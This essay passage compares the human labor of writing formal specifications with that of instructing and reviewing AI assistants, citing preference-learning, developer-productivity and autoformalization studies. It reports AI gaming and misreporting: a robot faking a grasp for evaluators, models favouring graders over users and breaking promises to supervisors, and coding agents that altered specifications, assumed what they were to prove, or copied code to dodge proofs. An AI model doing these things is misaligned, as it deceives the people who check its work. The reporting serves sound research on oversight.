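The closest thing to a like-for-like test of the two routes is nine years old. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Most people recognize a backflip at once, but a reward function for one has to refer to the robot's position, joints and speeds. So they had software learn the reward function from people's choices, in a loop with three parts running at the same time:

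1. The robot moved around, and reinforcement learning adjusted its behavior toward whatever the current reward estimate favored.
2. A person watched two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The person could also call it a tie or decline to compare them.
3. A neural network adjusted the reward estimate to fit all the choices so far.

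The third part works by turning rewards into predictions about the person. If R₁ and R₂ are the total estimated rewards for the two clips, the network predicts that the person will choose the first with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, this is about 73%. If the person chooses the second clip, the network shifts its estimates to make that choice less surprising. People also make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of choices were random, which turns 73% into about 71%. To save human time, they trained several networks and asked about the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most. (In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.)

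After 900 comparisons, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. The researchers made these comparisons themselves in less than an hour, an average of less than 4 seconds each. That is plausible, because contractors in the same study averaged 3 to 5 seconds per comparison.

The other half of the comparison is the reward function that took OpenAI's researchers two hours to write by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, prints the function, and it ends with this line:

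`return backroll * (1.0 + .3 * height + .1 * vel_act + .05 * backslide)`

The main term, `backroll`, is how fast the robot is rotating backward. The other terms reward height, pushing with the joints and moving backward. The phrase "do a backflip" doesn't determine the weights 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, so someone had to find values that worked. OpenAI found the resulting flip much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

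The comparisons therefore took less than half the time and gave a better flip, but they saved only an hour or so on a two-hour job, and the researchers who timed both methods had invented the faster one. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019), which proposed a rival method, later tried preference learning with only 350 comparisons. The agent's goal was to do as many backflips as possible in eight seconds, and it did one. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 350 comparisons take 18 to 29 minutes, so it may not be possible to shorten the hour by much, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

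The evaluators also had to remain available throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons for the video game Pong at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the ball in play indefinitely. In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI's researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the image to help evaluators judge depth. Noticing the trick and thinking to add the lines is the same kind of labor as K, the validation of a formal specification.

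Preferences about a language model's answers affect nearly every later request, whereas a reward function for backflips is useful only for backflips. The company that trains the model pays for those preferences once. With invented numbers, 100,000 comparisons that take two minutes each at $30 an hour cost $100,000. Over 100 million requests, that is a tenth of a cent per request. Companies pay much more than this for a reinforcement learning task, but they can spread that cost in the same way. The operator of a formal system gets a similar benefit from a shared library of definitions, but must pay the full cost of any specification nobody else needs.

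### The time users spend

Users must themselves put in q and r, the hours spent instructing the assistant and then reviewing and reworking the results. These hours are hard to observe separately, but a trial can compare the total time people take with and without AI. Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran such a trial between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects that the developers had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported all the time they spent on each task, including time spent on changes after another developer had reviewed the code, so the totals for tasks with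 AI include q, r and the time the developers spent writing code themselves.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed that AI had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers' misjudgment matters more to the objection about labor cost than the slowdown does. Becker and colleagues warn that the slowdown may not apply to other settings. These projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had very high standards, the developers knew them well, and the AI tools are now nearly two years old. But the belief that an assistant takes almost no labor comes largely from people's impressions of using one, and these developers underestimated the time they spent by about a third, even though most had used AI tools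 for tens or hundreds of hours.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It published the estimates in February 2026 and warned that they are an unreliable guide to the real effect (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
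| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, but METR worries more about which developers and tasks the trial left out. An increasing share of developers refused to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

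Suppose a developer has ten tasks, of which eight take two hours each with or without AI and two are like the ones this developer avoided. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

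Agents also made time harder to measure. Some developers did unrelated work while an agent ran, then struggled to report how long the first task had taken. If an agent runs for an hour and needs ten minutes of the developer's attention, only those ten minutes count in the accounting model, but the developer might report anything from ten to seventy minutes.

### Supervising agents in 2026

Agents now do much more of the work, but people still supervise most of it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that Google's developers review AI-generated code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on one of its models, finds that parts of AI research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. According to an October 2026 article in Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer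 or contribute. That figure doesn't measure how much time people spent, and steering could mean anything from a one-line correction to an afternoon's work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own, which gives a better idea of how much rework to expect. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

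Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends 15 minutes on the instructions and 30 minutes checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. The expected labor at the two success rates is

March: 0.75 + 0.77 × 3 = 3.06 hours

October: 0.75 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.37 hours

With March's agents, the researcher would have saved a little time by working alone. October's agents save about a fifth of the time, and rework makes up over two-thirds of the remaining labor. Writing the instructions, which the objection from cost compares with formalizing, takes 15 minutes in both cases. The rework estimate is probably too high, since people can often repair a failed attempt faster than they can start over. But half an hour of checking may be too little. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that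 the agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial work to correct. A researcher who skipped the checking would have a failed task more than half the time, sometimes without knowing it.

Running several agents at once reduces waiting time but not checking time. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at a time, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. If each result takes half an hour to check, four take two hours and 16 take eight hours. iXBT adds that, according to OpenAI, staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, so better models may not explain all of the rise in success rates.

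The people who supervise the agents still consider them very valuable. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. METR's first trial is a reason to be careful with such impressions, but other evidence also suggests large savings. Epoch AI looked at 7,524 changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each one. On a small but growing share of contributors' days, the estimate for one contributor's output exceeded 24 hours. If the estimates are roughly right, AI saved those contributors a lot of labor. However, the estimates don't include the hours the contributors themselves worked, which are needed to calculate q and r.

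There is less evidence about mistakes that get through review, which determine pA. One indirect measure is how often a company undoes a code change. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that Pichai, Google's chief executive, cited a one-third reduction in these rollbacks. This is encouraging, but better testing could also have contributed, and unnoticed mistakes don't lead to rollbacks. In research, checking an assistant's work may require an experiment. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as a new bottleneck in science, now that agents can propose hypotheses and design experiments.

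### Satisfying the grader instead of the user

A system that infers what someone wants can also serve the wrong party. In training, an assistant's reward comes from a grader, such as a reward model, and the eventual user is absent. The assistant may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). In one of their examples, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but the prompt also includes apparently stray data describing a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

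Ordinary testing can't detect reward-seeking reliably. As Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out, a model that pursues the grader's judgment and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore set the grader against someone else. They wrote fictional papers, news articles and textbooks in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated

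grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero, and one that sided with the user would have a negative gap. The second copy is needed because the documents might make a model use more comprehensions just by mentioning them so often.

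Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. The grader gap grew over the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small and changed much less. The training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

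The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish its task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether its documents described a grader that rewards honesty or one that rewards finishing the task. This mattered much less for the early version. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

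To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues also tested models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack. That version's average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, that had learned to reward-hack less strongly.

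These results don't give a rate for the assistants people use today, because the o3 versions had no safety training and the documents were written to create a conflict. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8. In that report, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though a model can be aware of a grader without acting on what the grader rewards.

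Systems that work to a formal specification can also exploit a grader, as AlphaEvolve did when its scoring functions tested a condition only at sample points. But the operator of such a system wrote the scoring function and can read and correct it. An assistant's user usually doesn't see the grader used to train the assistant, and has to find its effects by reviewing the results. This raises Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits, because an assistant that has learned what graders overlook may make mistakes that its user also overlooks. Suppose an hour of review normally catches 80% of mistakes, but only 40% of these. If each further hour catches 40% of those that remain, the user needs a little over three hours to catch 80% of them.

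## Having AI write the formal specification

An operator can ask a language model to write a formal specification, a kind of translation researchers call autoformalization. Since late 2025, it has become cheap enough for one person to formalize much of a textbook. But published prices nearly always cover both statements and proofs, while an operator who hands a goal to a solver needs only the statements. How much labor the operator saves depends on how much of each price went to the statements and on who checked them.

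### Two textbooks

Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, reports the lowest price, about $100. He gave a coding agent a topology textbook and a little-known proof checker called Megalodon, and a script sent the agent the same short prompt whenever it had been idle for a minute. The agent wrote about 130,000 lines between December 22 and January 4, using half a month of a $200 monthly subscription. Urban notes that the same usage would have cost much more at per-token prices.

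Nearly all of those lines are proofs, which a separate solver would write if there were one. One result, the Tietze extension theorem, is about extending a continuous function from part of a space to the whole space. Its two statements take a dozen lines, and the main step of the proof takes 10,369. The agent spent almost four hours working through an infinite construction one term at a time before it went back and built the theory it was missing.

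Early on, the agent sometimes wrote a stub instead of a full statement, or stated only a special case of a general theorem. Urban told it to be more careful and once or twice had it look for and remove such inaccuracies, so the agent did this checking too.

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run at Meta, in which about 30,000 agents, all using Claude 4.5 Opus, took a week to formalize a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics with more than 500 pages. The agents stated all 340 target definitions and theorems in Lean and proved the theorems. Gloeckle and colleagues put the cost at about $100,000, or $300 per target, which they judge to be equal to or less than the salaries of a team of human experts.

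Both sides of that comparison are estimates. An agent rereads its whole conversation at every turn, and AI companies charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored. The logs don't show how often this discount applied. Without it, the bill would have been $430,000, of which $14,000 was for output. To estimate the discount, Gloeckle and colleagues assumed that every conversation had the average length of T = 54.8 turns, that storing text costs twice the normal input price, and that rereading it costs a tenth. The input bill then becomes

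$416,000 × (0.05T² + 3.05T) / (0.5T² + 0.5T) ≈ $86,000

and output brings the total to $100,000.

They show no calculation for the salaries, but Van Doorn's figure of several days for a one-page textbook proof allows a rough one. At three days a page and $800 a day, 500 pages would cost $1.2 million. Not every page is a proof, but even the undiscounted bill looks cheap by comparison.

In the logs, "sketchers", the agents that wrote the statements and left the proofs blank, account for less than 0.01% of tokens. That is probably much too low, because token counts are missing for the first hours of the run. Reviewers that compared the mathematics with the book used 4.5%, and agents that wrote proofs and repaired the code used 84%. Some of those repairs were to definitions, so the 84% includes some work on the specification. If statements accounted for 5% of the spending, they cost about $15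 each.

People only spot-checked the key statements. The hardest definition was the Bender–Knuth involution, which the book takes five pages to set up. In each row of a table of numbers, it swaps the counts of k and k + 1 among the entries that are free to change, so three free 1s and one free 2 become one 1 and three 2s. The agents defined it twice and got it wrong both times. One version ignored the rules about which entries are free, and the other picked the wrong entries to change. Agents proved the lemmas that happened to hold for a faulty version. For the rest, they left comments and counterexamples but failed to trace the problem to its source.

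Gloeckle and colleagues see textbooks as an investment in shared vocabulary. They estimate that 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks would provide the definitions needed to state most modern research theorems. At $100,000 each, the textbooks would cost $100 million to $1 billion, though the team thinks better organization of the agents could cut this by a factor of 3 to 10. This cost is V for most of mathematics in the accounting model.

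### Research papers

*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library for research that combines economics and computer science. By June 2026 it contained 11 fully formalized papers, seven of them Garg's own, and three partial ones. A paper takes a little under a week's quota on a $200-a-month plan, or roughly $50. At per-token prices, the project's usage through early June came to $16,416, about $900 for each of the 18 or so papers then finished or under way. Neither figure includes Garg's time. He wrote no Lean, but he watched the AI agent and stepped in when it got stuck. In one case, the agent wrote long stretches of unnecessary proof because it had overlooked that a paper's assumptions kept a denominator from being zero.

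The library keeps statements and proofs apart. Each paper has one short file with its definitions and theorem statements, and the proofs go elsewhere. Garg's paper on surge pricing for drivers has 24 statements to review and 142,131 lines of Lean in all. For every statement, a dashboard displays four things:

- the wording in the original paper
- the Lean version
- a translation of the Lean back into ordinary mathematics, by a model that hasn't seen the paper
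- a second model's verdict on whether the back-translation matches the original

A person then records whether the Lean translation is right. By June, people had checked 10 of the 293 statements in the 14 papers, while the models had judged that 290 of the 293 matched their translations. Garg warns that the judge may repeat the translator's mistakes, since the same kind of agent does both jobs.

He calls human checking the key bottleneck, and a rough calculation supports him. The average paper has 21 statements. If each took ten minutes to check, an expert paid $200 an hour would need three and a half hours and cost $700, many times the price of the subscription.

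Ten minutes may not be enough. One of the definitions is for Thompson sampling, a way to choose among options by drawing a random guess at the value of each and picking the option with the highest guess. Garg prints the Lean version and says that people who don't know Lean, himself included, can't easily tell whether it is right. Most operators would be in his position of knowing what the definition should mean but not being able to check it confidently.

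A later project, *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), did include the human check. Its agents formalized 20 papers on mathematical optimization, using a library of definitions prepared in advance. Four experts, two per paper, then compared all 494 items with the originals and judged 473 of them (95.7%) faithful. (In LEAN-GAP, an AI judge put the best agent's rate at about half.) The 21 errors were in seven of the papers, so an operator who relied on a whole paper would have had a 35% chance of getting at least one wrong statement. All 20 projects compiled, including the seven with errors.

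For two of these papers, Bai and colleagues also report token counts from tests of the separate stages. The statements alone took 60 million and 13 million tokens, compared with 275 million and 48 million for statements and proofs in the main run. These shares, 22% and 28%, are much larger than in the textbook, perhaps partly because a checking agent sent many drafts back for repair.

An AI agent can also change a statement while trying to prove it. After repeated failures, the agents in *Paper2Lean* could add an assumption that seemed to be missing. Sometimes this restored a condition the author had left unstated, but in one case an agent assumed key facts it was supposed to prove. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), about a probability textbook, lists assuming what should be proved among the common failures of AI-written theorems, along with proving only a special case.

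### Asking about examples instead of formulas

An operator who can't read Lean may still be able to say what a program should do with a particular input. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder around this idea. It works in a loop:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a number of candidate programs and tests.
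3. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks the test that divides the programs most evenly.
4. The user says whether the test is right or wrong, or that the function has no defined result for that input.
5. TiCoder discards the programs that disagree with a right-or-wrong answer. It then asks about another test or shows the programs that are left, together with the tests the user approved.

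For example, a user asks for a function that recognizes lowercase words joined by an underscore. TiCoder shows the user the string "aa_bb_cc" to accept or reject. The user rejects it because they meant exactly two words, and TiCoder discards every candidate program that accepts three.

TiCoder scores each test by counting the candidate programs that pass and those that fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. A test that two programs pass and three fail scores 2/3. One that all five pass scores 0, because the expected answer wouldn't eliminate any of them. This keeps the number of questions down, but it also means TiCoder won't ask about a misreading that all the candidates share.

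Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. In each of three tasks, the programmers had to find the one correct program among five. They succeeded 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time when they first accepted or rejected two tests. They also reported less mental effort with TiCoder, and their average time fell from 5.5 minutes to 4.7, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. The conditions were favorable because the researchers had chosen tests that would eliminate at least one wrong program.

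In a third version, participants had to supply the expected output themselves, and the success rate was 64%, which wasn't significantly better than 40%. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that some people would also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. Either mistake makes TiCoder throw out the correct program.

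In the accounting model, a few yes-or-no answers replace some of K. The approved tests are a partial formal specification that the user did not have to write. The user can keep them to check later versions of the program.

### Two trials on software

*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), an IBM Research case study in online banking, argues that language models change the economics of specification. Engineers can write and review a specification in ordinary language with light mathematics, and treat the code as output that nobody has to read line by line.

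Spiwack (2026) tried a strict form of this in *Are we formal proofs yet?* and was disappointed. Spiwack, who did his PhD on proofs about programs, wrote the specifications for a small SAT solver and left nearly all the code and every proof to an AI agent. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true. For "a or b, and not a", it should answer that a is false and b is true. The goal is easy to state. The solver must return only answers that make the formula true, and report that there is no answer only when none exists.

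The trouble came from the main invariant, a condition that has to hold throughout the program's run. It took about 50 lines, and Spiwack left parts out. The agent would spend a long time on a proof, whether or not it succeeded, and then he would revise the invariant and try again. He concluded that this was much faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but he would probably have finished sooner by just writing the program.

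This is one person's impression of one small project, and he gives no timings. It also overstates the labor of specifying, because the invariant was a step toward proving that the code met the goal, not part of the goal itself, and a better prover might have found it without help. On the other hand, a SAT solver has an unusually clear goal, and Spiwack says that the parts that read the input and handle commands had no real specification.

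He also had to read the code, because his specification didn't determine how the program worked. A solver that tries every combination of true and false would meet the goal as stated above. With 50 variables, it might have to try about 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take 13 days at a billion a second. The agent also took shortcuts. It changed his specifications, assumed lemmas it was supposed to prove, and once copied the entire program to avoid proving that a revision was correct. Spiwack recommends keeping the important statements in a separate place where changes are easy to notice, as Garg's library does.

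*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) tested AI models on software already in use, the payment system of Dubray's own restaurant. The models read about 3,000 lines of its code and wrote rules for how each action changes the state of a payment. Dubray graded the rules by replaying 101 recorded steps and comparing the results. Claude Fable 5 got every step right in all 15 attempts. The accuracy of weaker models depended heavily on the format he asked for. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 96% when it could write a plain function and 0% when it had to use the most elaborate format.

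A perfect score means that the specification matches the code, including its mistakes. In a separate audit, AI agents using a model checker found seven gaps in how the system handled failures. In test runs, the system recorded payments of $16.80 for orders of $21.80 and marked the orders as paid. Those runs were among the recorded steps, so a specification had to reproduce the error to get a perfect score.

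The audit and a verified fix took roughly a day of machine-driven work, which is very little for production software. But finding two of the problems required information from outside the code. First, the tests had used a software stand-in for the payment company, and both the stand-in and the restaurant's code looked for a duplicate payment's ID in a field that the real service doesn't send. One request to the company's own test service exposed this. Second, an early version of the fix issued refunds automatically. Dubray objected because the system has no separate refund permissions, so every employee would have been able to issue them. Stating that rule took him almost no time, but checking against the code could not have produced it.

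### If people write the specification

The models in these projects learned from human writing, so Kumar and Garrabrant's condition on who may write specifications rules them out. Using one to save labor could defeat the purpose of a system designed to avoid human models, depending on how the operator divides the work between people, a translator and a solver.

The simplest way to meet the condition is to have people write the specification and validate it with help from a prover that reports contradictions and counterexamples. All of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons for leaving out human models then still apply, provided the specification doesn't itself describe people in detail. One of those reasons is a worry about bugs. In OpenAI's 2019 work on fine-tuning from human preferences, a coding error flipped the sign of the reward, and while the researchers slept, the model learned to write the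 sexually explicit text that raters had been told to score lowest. If the goal were a theorem, the same error would make the system search for a disproof.

The drawback is that people must still produce S and K, which takes anywhere from a few hours for a well-posed mathematical problem to months for a system like seL4. AI could still take over the proofs, but the solver would have to work without human models, and the agents that produced the cheap proofs described here all had them.

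V is a harder case. Read strictly, the condition also excludes any library that language models helped write. That seems stricter than the reasons behind it require, at least in mathematics, because a correct definition of the zeta function contains the same information whoever wrote it. People could write their own version of an important definition and have a prover show that it is equivalent to the library's. Gloeckle and colleagues' agents did something similar when they ended up with two definitions of the same object and proved them equivalent.

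### If a language model translates for a solver without human models

The operator could instead let a language model draft the specification and give only the finished text to a solver that has no model of people. Lahiri describes a system, 3DGen, that divides the work roughly this way. AI agents translate the prose documents that define internet protocols into a specialized formal language, and a verified compiler turns the result into code that reads network data. 3DGen has produced code for 20 standard formats. The compiler has no model of people, but unlike the solver, it doesn't have to search for a solution, because the specification already determines the program.

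The operator still has to validate the draft, which is most of the remaining labor. Writing the statement costs a few dollars, but an expert has to spend time reading it. Questions like TiCoder's might replace some of that reading. If drafts are right 95.7% of the time, as in *Paper2Lean*, and a reviewer catches half of the faulty ones, about 2% of the accepted statements will be wrong. However, the translator in that study had not learned to produce what reviewers approve of. A model trained on human approval might write faulty specifications that look right to reviewers, who would then catch fewer of them.

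So Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits now applies to the specification rather than the solver's result. That is still an improvement, because auditing the result is still useful as long as the specification is sound. The specification is also far shorter than the solver's output (24 statements compared with 142,131 lines in Garg's longest case), and people can examine it before the solver starts.

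Their other reasons hold only in part. A sign error in the solver still reverses a formal goal rather than a human preference. But the translator can still manipulate people, and someone else can still exploit whatever it has learned about their values. How much this matters depends on how capable the translator is and what else it can do. An operator who already uses a language model every day adds little risk by having it write a postcondition.

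The specification can also give the solver a model of people. A translator asked for a good transit network might write a scoring function that predicts how satisfied riders will be, and the solver would then search for whatever scores highly on that prediction. The operator could forbid such components and allow only quantities like travel time and cost, but someone would then have to decide how much each minute is worth. This problem hardly arises when the goal is to prove a theorem about prime numbers.

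The operator also has to control revisions. When the solver finds a contradiction in a specification, the easiest response is to let the translator fix it and try again. In *Paper2Lean* and in Spiwack's trial, agents that could change a statement sometimes made it worse. Requiring a person to approve every change prevents this but increases the time spent on K.

### If a narrow translator learns without human data

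A program that translates informal text into formal language doesn't necessarily have to understand people. In experiments in 2018, Urban and his colleagues trained a neural network on a large synthetic collection of paired texts. One text in each pair was in LaTeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians use, and the other came from Mizar, an older proof-checking system with a large library. Urban found the network surprisingly good at translating the informal LaTeX into formal Mizar.

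Such a translator would be trained only on sentences that software had generated from formal statements. People wrote the Mizar library and presumably the rules for turning it into sentences, so the translator would contain some traces of them, but far fewer than a model trained on the internet. Nearly all of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons would still apply. The operator would validate the specification, and could do some of this by reading the stylized English instead of the logic. But nobody appears to have tested such a translator on operators' requests, so its cost is unknown.

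NASA's FRET is a rough guide to a narrow translator, because it also translates without understanding people. Engineers using it didn't have to write formulas, but they still had to notice that their requirements let an aircraft land by flying backwards. A narrow translator likewise couldn't supply what the operator left out. Given "remove the duplicates", it would have to reject the request or apply one fixed meaning every time. To get [1, 3, 4], the operator would have to write something like "keep each number that occurs exactly once, in the original order".

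## Does the cost gap rule out systems without human models?

Written out as an argument, the objection from cost has four premises:

1. On each task, stating the goal formally takes far more labor than instructing an assistant.
2. The difference will last.
3. Reusing the specification, reviewing less and making fewer mistakes don't make up for it.
4. Developers choose between designs mainly on labor cost.

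The conclusion depends on all four premises. The first three fit a small, one-off job well. But the argument must hold for the tasks where someone would want a system without human models, and many of those are neither small nor one-off.

### How particular the operator is

Writing a formal goal has taken from a few hours (AlphaEvolve's problems) to months (seL4), while writing an instruction takes minutes. But instructions get longer as the operator becomes more particular about the result. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, prove that beyond a certain point, a description of a result in ordinary language can't be shorter than a formal one.

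They define a task's specificity, σ, as the number of bits a result must share with the one the user has in mind. "Generate a poem" has a low σ because a great many poems will do, while reproducing a particular picture has the highest possible σ. A description in ordinary language needs at least σ bits, plus an overhead Δ for using a language that has to cover every subject. Writing the result directly in its own format takes H bits to single it out from all possible results, plus R bits of redundancy. Ordinary language can therefore be shorter only if

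σ < H + R − Δ

If H = 1,000, R = 100 and Δ = 300, the threshold is 800 bits. A user who needs 200 bits might manage with a 500-bit description, compared with 1,100 bits for writing the result directly. A user who needs 900 bits has to write at least 1,200, so describing the result takes longer than producing it. Wagner and colleagues calculate that singling out one 250 by 250 pixel color image from all possible ones would take about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel.

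They mention that misunderstandings and second attempts add to the labor of using ordinary language, which lowers the threshold, and that learning a formal language takes effort, which raises it.

The theorem only partly applies to the choice between a human-model-free system and an assistant. Wagner and colleagues use "formal description" to mean the finished code or pixels, whereas an operator who writes a formal specification leaves the solver to produce those. Such a specification can also leave choices open, as seL4's did about which thread runs next. The proof also assumes that the system learns about a request only from the description, but a coding agent can read the operator's files. Finally, a shorter text isn't always quicker to write.

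Still, the theorem shows why a one-sentence instruction can be enough. Either the operator doesn't care about most of the details, or the assistant can guess them. One of these is usually true when someone asks for a bar chart of sales data. An engineer who cares about every way a payment can fail will have to write pages for either kind of system, so the first premise isn't true of every task.

### Whether the gap will last

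Cost has kept formal specification out of most companies for decades. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* attributes this to older notations such as Z, VDM and B, which few engineers can read, let alone write. *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the work of keeping a specification up to date as another cost.

AI is now reducing part of this labor. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a study at BMW in which software turned short feature requests into test scenarios written in Gherkin, a structured form of English. The software took less than five minutes, and practitioners reported that it often saved a full developer-day per feature. But people then had to check that the scenarios expressed what they wanted. In the accounting model, S fell sharply but much of K remained. The paper also cites a review of 74 studies on using language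 models for requirements, which found that industry has so far made little use of them.

The formal vocabulary may also come to require less labor, though the amount depends partly on how the field organizes itself. In *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, Galois, a company that specializes in formal methods, complains of dozens of incompatible formal definitions of the C language and of related matters such as how memory behaves. A project that changes tools may have to rebuild its vocabulary. Galois wants one shared foundation for each major language and expects AI to speed up the work.

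Most of these savings come from language models, so an operator who lets only people write specifications will see S fall more slowly.

Assistants are also taking less labor to use. Based on the success rates OpenAI reported for its research agents, the expected labor on a three-hour task fell from about 3.1 hours in March 2026 to 2.4 in October. The gap is the difference between the labor required by the two approaches. Both amounts are falling, and nobody has measured which is falling faster, so the second premise is a guess.

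### An example with reuse

Suppose a specification takes 40 hours to write and validate, including any missing definitions, and each use then takes 0.1 hours of human work. With an assistant, each use takes 0.25 hours of instruction and 1.75 hours of review and rework. If both routes are equally likely to go wrong, the specification saves 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 hours per use. By the break-even formula,

40 / 1.9 ≈ 21.05

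so the specification has paid for itself by the 22nd use. A team that does the task once a week gets there in about five months. After 100 uses, it has spent 50 hours instead of 200.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on some of them. Each row below changes one thing about the example.

| Change | Hours saved per use | Uses needed before the specification is cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- |
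| None | 1.9 | 22 |
| The specification takes 8 hours | 1.9 | 5 |
| The specification takes 400 hours | 1.9 | 211 |
| Instructing the assistant takes no time | 1.65 | 25 |
| Reviewing the assistant's work takes 0.5 hours | 0.65 | 62 |
| Reviewing the assistant's work takes no time | 0.15 | 267 |
| The formal route still needs half the review | 1.025 | 40 |
| The formal route still needs 90% of the review | 0.325 | 124 |

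Eliminating the time spent typing instructions, which the objection emphasizes, would only move the break-even point from 22 uses to 25. The time spent reviewing the assistant's work matters much more, so the objection gets stronger if assistants become reliable enough for people to stop checking.

The last two rows are for specifications that cover only part of what the operator cares about. Amazon's, for example, left out how quickly a database must respond. A scoring function for a transit network might cover travel time and cost, but people would still have to judge whether the stations feel safe, so the specification would replace only some of the review.

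Changing requirements can remove the benefit of a formal specification. Suppose the requirements change every ten uses. The assistant's user mentions the change in the next instruction, while revising the formal specification takes 20 hours. The revisions average two hours per use, more than the 1.9 hours the specification saves, so the operator never recovers the original 40 hours.

### An example with high stakes

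A specification that someone uses only once can still pay for itself if a mistake would be expensive enough. Keep the original hours, price them at $150 each, and suppose that an unnoticed miss happens 0.5% of the time on the formal route and 2% of the time with the assistant. If a miss costs L, the expected costs are

Formal route: $150 × 40.1 + 0.005L = $6,015 + 0.005L

A: $150 × 2 + 0.02L = $300 + 0.02L

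The two are equal when L = $5,715 / 0.015 = $381,000. A flaw that loses customers' data could easily cost more than that, but a mistake in a sales chart almost never would.

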